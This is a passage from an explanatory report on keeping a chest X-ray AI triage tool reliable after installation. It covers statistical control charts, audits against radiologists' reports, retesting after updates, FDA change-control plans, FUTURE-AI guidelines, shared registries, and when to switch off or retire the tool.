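Comparing the tool's output with radiologists' reports doesn't work for every product. It's hard to use a report to confirm a measurement that people don't normally make by hand, and a score for future disease risk can be checked only by waiting to see whether the disease develops. Brady and colleagues also suggest regularly running the tool on a fixed set of known cases. This can detect a change in the model but not in the scanner, because it reuses old images.

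### A control chart for the triage tool

A control chart tracks a number over time and triggers an alarm when it moves further than chance would normally explain. Brady and colleagues suggest such alerts for monthly changes in how often a tool reports a finding. At the promised sensitivity and specificity, the triage tool should flag 54 of the month's 60 collapsed lungs and 57 of the other 1,140 X-rays, for a total of 111, or 9.25% of all X-rays. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies by chance, is

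> √(1,200 × 0.0925 × 0.9075) ≈ 10

Charts usually place the limits three standard deviations either side of the average. The alarm here would go off below 81 flags or above 141. These are the expected results in four different months:

| Month | Collapsed lungs | Found by the tool | False alarms | Total flags | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 54 | 57 | 111 | No |
| Twice as many collapsed lungs | 120 | 108 | 54 | 162 | Yes |
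| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 60 | 36 | 57 | 93 | No |
| Sensitivity falls to 60%, false alarms rise | 60 | 36 | 75 | 111 | No |

A nearby trauma unit might have closed before the second month, sending more injured patients to this hospital. In that case, the tool is working as promised, and the alarm went off only because the patients changed. If an engineer raised the tool's threshold until the flags returned to 111, the tool would miss more collapsed lungs.

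In the third month the tool misses 24 collapsed lungs instead of 6, but the total stays within the limits. If the fault continued, the alarm would have only about a 9% chance of going off each month, so the hospital would wait an average of 11 months for it. In that time the tool would miss about 200 extra collapsed lungs.

A cumulative chart can find such a fault sooner by adding up small shortfalls. Each month, the hospital could add how far the number of flags fell below 102, the midpoint between 111 and 93, or subtract how far it rose above 102, without letting the total go below zero. With an alarm set at 30, the chart would find the fault in about four months on average. But no chart of total flags would detect the fault in the fourth month, when the extra false alarms exactly replace the missing detections.

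Comparing the tool with radiologists' reports works much better here. If the radiologists find all 60 collapsed lungs, the tool should have flagged about 54 of them, and would rarely flag fewer than 47 by chance. If it flagged only 36, the hospital would almost certainly get an alarm in the first month.

That depends on the radiologists reading independently, because the more they rely on the tool, the more their reports will overstate its sensitivity. Suppose they trust the tool's "normal" marks and overlook half of the 24 collapsed lungs it misses. Their reports would then list 48 cases, of which the tool flagged 36, so its sensitivity would appear to be 75% instead of 60%.

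To reduce this problem, a radiologist can reread a random sample of unflagged X-rays without seeing the tool's mark or the first report. In a sample of 200, the radiologist would expect to find about four missed collapsed lungs if the tool's sensitivity is 60%, and about one if it is 90%. One month's sample is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over time. The hospital can also search its records for patients whose X-rays the tool marked "normal" but who needed a chest drain within a few days. The same kind of audit takes years for cancer screening.

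Every extra chart brings more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, chance alone triggers an alarm about once in 370 readings. A hospital that kept a daily chart for each of 20 tools would get about 20 false alarms a year, and someone would have to investigate each one.

### What to retest after a change

Brady and colleagues want hospitals to repeat their local test whenever the AI software or the equipment used with it changes in a relevant way. They cite a breast-screening product whose update substantially changed the share of women called back for more tests, so its users had to reset the threshold. How much a hospital needs to retest depends on the change:

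| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New scanner or exposure settings | Accuracy on new images from that machine, and the number of flags and rejected images |
| Update to the image archive or network | Whether each result reaches the right patient's record on time |
| New threshold | Sensitivity and false alarms, recalculated from stored scores |
| New version of the model | The whole acceptance test, including every subgroup |
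| New ward or type of patient | The whole acceptance test, on patients of that type |

When the model changes, the hospital should run both versions on the same images and look at the cases where their results differ. Suppose the old version found 180 of 200 collapsed lungs and the new one finds 184. The new version might have found six that the old one missed and missed two that the old one found, or it might have gained 20 and lost 16. In the second situation, radiologists who have learned the old version's weak points would have to learn a different set, and the hospital should find out what the 16 patients have in common.

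### How the FDA handles updates

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to ask the FDA to review it again. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and it assesses their risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then update the device without a new application for each change the plan covers.

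For the triage tool, a plan might allow the supplier to retrain the model on images from new scanners. It might require each new version to reach 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a test set kept out of training. Only versions that passed could go to hospitals straight away. The supplier would need a new application to make the tool detect pneumonia as well.

The pass mark should stay the same for every update. If the plan instead allowed each version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule.

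The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the final text added a section on version control. The August 2025 edition that Brown and Szewczyk describe also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. The approach is spreading. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans.

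A plan helps the supplier fix known faults quickly, but the supplier's test may not include a particular hospital's scanners or patients, so an update can meet every condition in the plan and still change how many cases the system flags there. Hospitals therefore need advance notice of updates that the FDA will not review individually, and preferably the right to delay those updates until they have tested them.

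**Guidance on the whole lifecycle.** The FDA's broader guidance for AI devices has taken longer. A draft published in January 2025 covers what a manufacturer should submit and how it should manage a device over its lifetime (FDA, 2025). The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal year 2026. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. The agency aims to finish it within 12 months, but until then manufacturers have only the draft.

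The FDA is also working on how to use evidence from ordinary care. MedTech Dive reported that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2026 included final guidance on real-world evidence, which had been in draft since December 2023. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on devices that use generative AI, including how to match the amount of monitoring to the risk. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no requirements, and adds that manufacturers may have to monitor both their product and the general-purpose model underneath it. Monitoring the model would be difficult if another company controls it and changes it without explaining how.

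Monitoring after release becomes more important if regulators check less beforehand. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said a new framework for AI would move in a "deregulatory direction" and stressed monitoring after devices reach the market, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). New guidance that month also made it easier for some software that advises doctors to avoid FDA review. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for that exemption, as Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains, so the triage tool would still need authorisation. A hospital's own test might be the only independent check on an exempt tool that works only from written records.

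Recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, are a poor substitute for monitoring. A low recall rate may only mean that nobody is checking, since users have no obvious reason to complain about a tool that gradually loses sensitivity. Comparisons of recall rates also need to account for how long the products have been on sale. For example, if 4% of AI devices and 4% of other devices have been recalled, but the AI devices have been on sale for an average of two years and the others for ten, the AI devices' yearly rate is five times as high.

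### What the guidelines ask for

Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE-AI*, offer 30 recommendations for healthcare AI, which 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on over two years. They rate 13 of the recommendations as more important for tools in clinical use than for research prototypes, and the other 17 as equally important for both. On reliability after installation, they agree with the radiology societies on most points:

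| | FUTURE-AI | Five radiology societies |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Test on local patients and in local routines, and recalibrate if performance drops | Use the five-step test, or at least compare local data with the supplier's |
| Routine checks | Look for missing inputs and implausible outputs, and log predictions, clinical decisions and problems | Track inputs, unprocessed images and disagreement with reports |
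| Full review | Periodically, for example every year | At least every year, and after relevant changes |
| Responsibility | Assign people to audit, maintain and supervise the tool, and settle who is liable for errors | Set up a local oversight group and a plan for dealing with failures |

Lekadir and colleagues also want developers to build in quality checks, logging and calibrated estimates of uncertainty. Brady and colleagues want regulators to ask developers for a range of expected performance instead of a single accuracy figure, and for the conditions in which the product fails. They also want suppliers to give users a named contact for reporting unexpected errors.

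These recommendations are expert opinions about good practice. Fewer than 5% of the FUTURE-AI experts disagreed with any recommendation, which shows that the recommendations are widely acceptable, but not that hospitals that follow them have fewer errors. A yearly review is also a low standard for a tool like this one. If the tool's sensitivity fell to 60% the day after a review, it could miss more than 200 extra collapsed lungs before the next review.

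The societies' statement is also inconsistent about that minimum. It calls for a yearly review of every tool's performance in one passage, but a yearly review of the need to assess performance in another. A hospital could comply with the second version by deciding every year that no test was necessary.

### What hospitals do, and who pays

Practice has lagged well behind this advice. Brady and colleagues cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess the accuracy of their AI tools. Many respondents who didn't plan to buy AI worried about extra work. The survey predates 2024, so monitoring may have become more common, but the reasons for neglecting it remain.

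Brady and colleagues say that the licence is typically only a small part of what an AI tool costs. The hospital also pays for legal work, installation, training, computers, maintenance and monitoring. In early 2024 they knew of no specific rule that required manufacturers to monitor a tool's performance over time, so most of the monitoring fell to the hospital. A hospital can make the supplier pay for retesting after each update, but it should keep control of the test cases so that the supplier doesn't grade its own work.

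Keeping a system reliable takes the authority to act as well as money. Brady and colleagues call for a plan that covers whom to notify when performance drops, what to do, and how the department will work during the investigation. Lekadir and colleagues list shutting the system down as a possible response to a risk. The radiologist on duty should be able to switch off a triage tool immediately, because the department can go back to reading scans in order of arrival. Turning it back on should require the oversight group's approval, because a busy department might otherwise restart it before anyone has found the fault.

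If the hospital has cut its radiologists' hours because of the tool, managers may want to wait for stronger evidence before switching it off. Before anyone is under pressure to keep the tool running, the hospital should agree on which results require a shutdown.

### Whether smaller hospitals can keep up

One objection to this testing is that only large hospitals have enough staff for it. Suppose monitoring takes 20 hours of staff time a month whatever the hospital's size. That is one minute per X-ray for a hospital that reads 1,200 a month, but ten minutes for one that reads 120, which is longer than a radiologist would need to read the image. The small hospital would also see only six collapsed lungs a month, so it would need ten months to collect as much evidence as the large hospital collects in a month.

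Brady and colleagues think that building a continuous monitoring system would be too expensive for most institutions. The FUTURE-AI group considered recommending that independent third parties carry out clinical evaluations, but decided this was impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. Small hospitals, which often have the fewest radiologists, may have to go without useful tools if the rules are too demanding, but their patients will suffer more of the undetected errors if the rules are too weak.

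Brady and colleagues propose registries in which many hospitals record how the same product performs. Ten small hospitals together would see 60 collapsed lungs a month and could share the cost of the software and the staff who examine the results. Pilot projects had begun by early 2024, but Brady and colleagues expected demand to be limited unless regulators required monitoring.

A registry could still miss a fault at one hospital. If a new scanner reduced sensitivity from 90% to 60% at one of the ten hospitals, the combined sensitivity would fall only to 87%. The registry therefore has to record the hospital, scanner and software version for each result. If several hospitals have the same scanner, their combined results could reveal a fault that none of them could detect alone. A fault caused by one hospital's own settings would be much harder to find this way, so each hospital still needs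 a basic local test and someone who can switch the tool off.

### Retiring the tool

A hospital should eventually replace a tool that its supplier no longer supports or that no longer does better than the alternatives. Hospitals don't always do this promptly, as the continued use of Epic's first sepsis model shows.

The safest way to replace the triage tool is to run its successor silently alongside it for a few weeks and compare the two on the same patients. Before switching off a tool that has no successor, the hospital has to restore the reading time the tool saved. It should also keep the old tool's results and version history, because a patient may ask years later why nobody noticed a collapsed lung.
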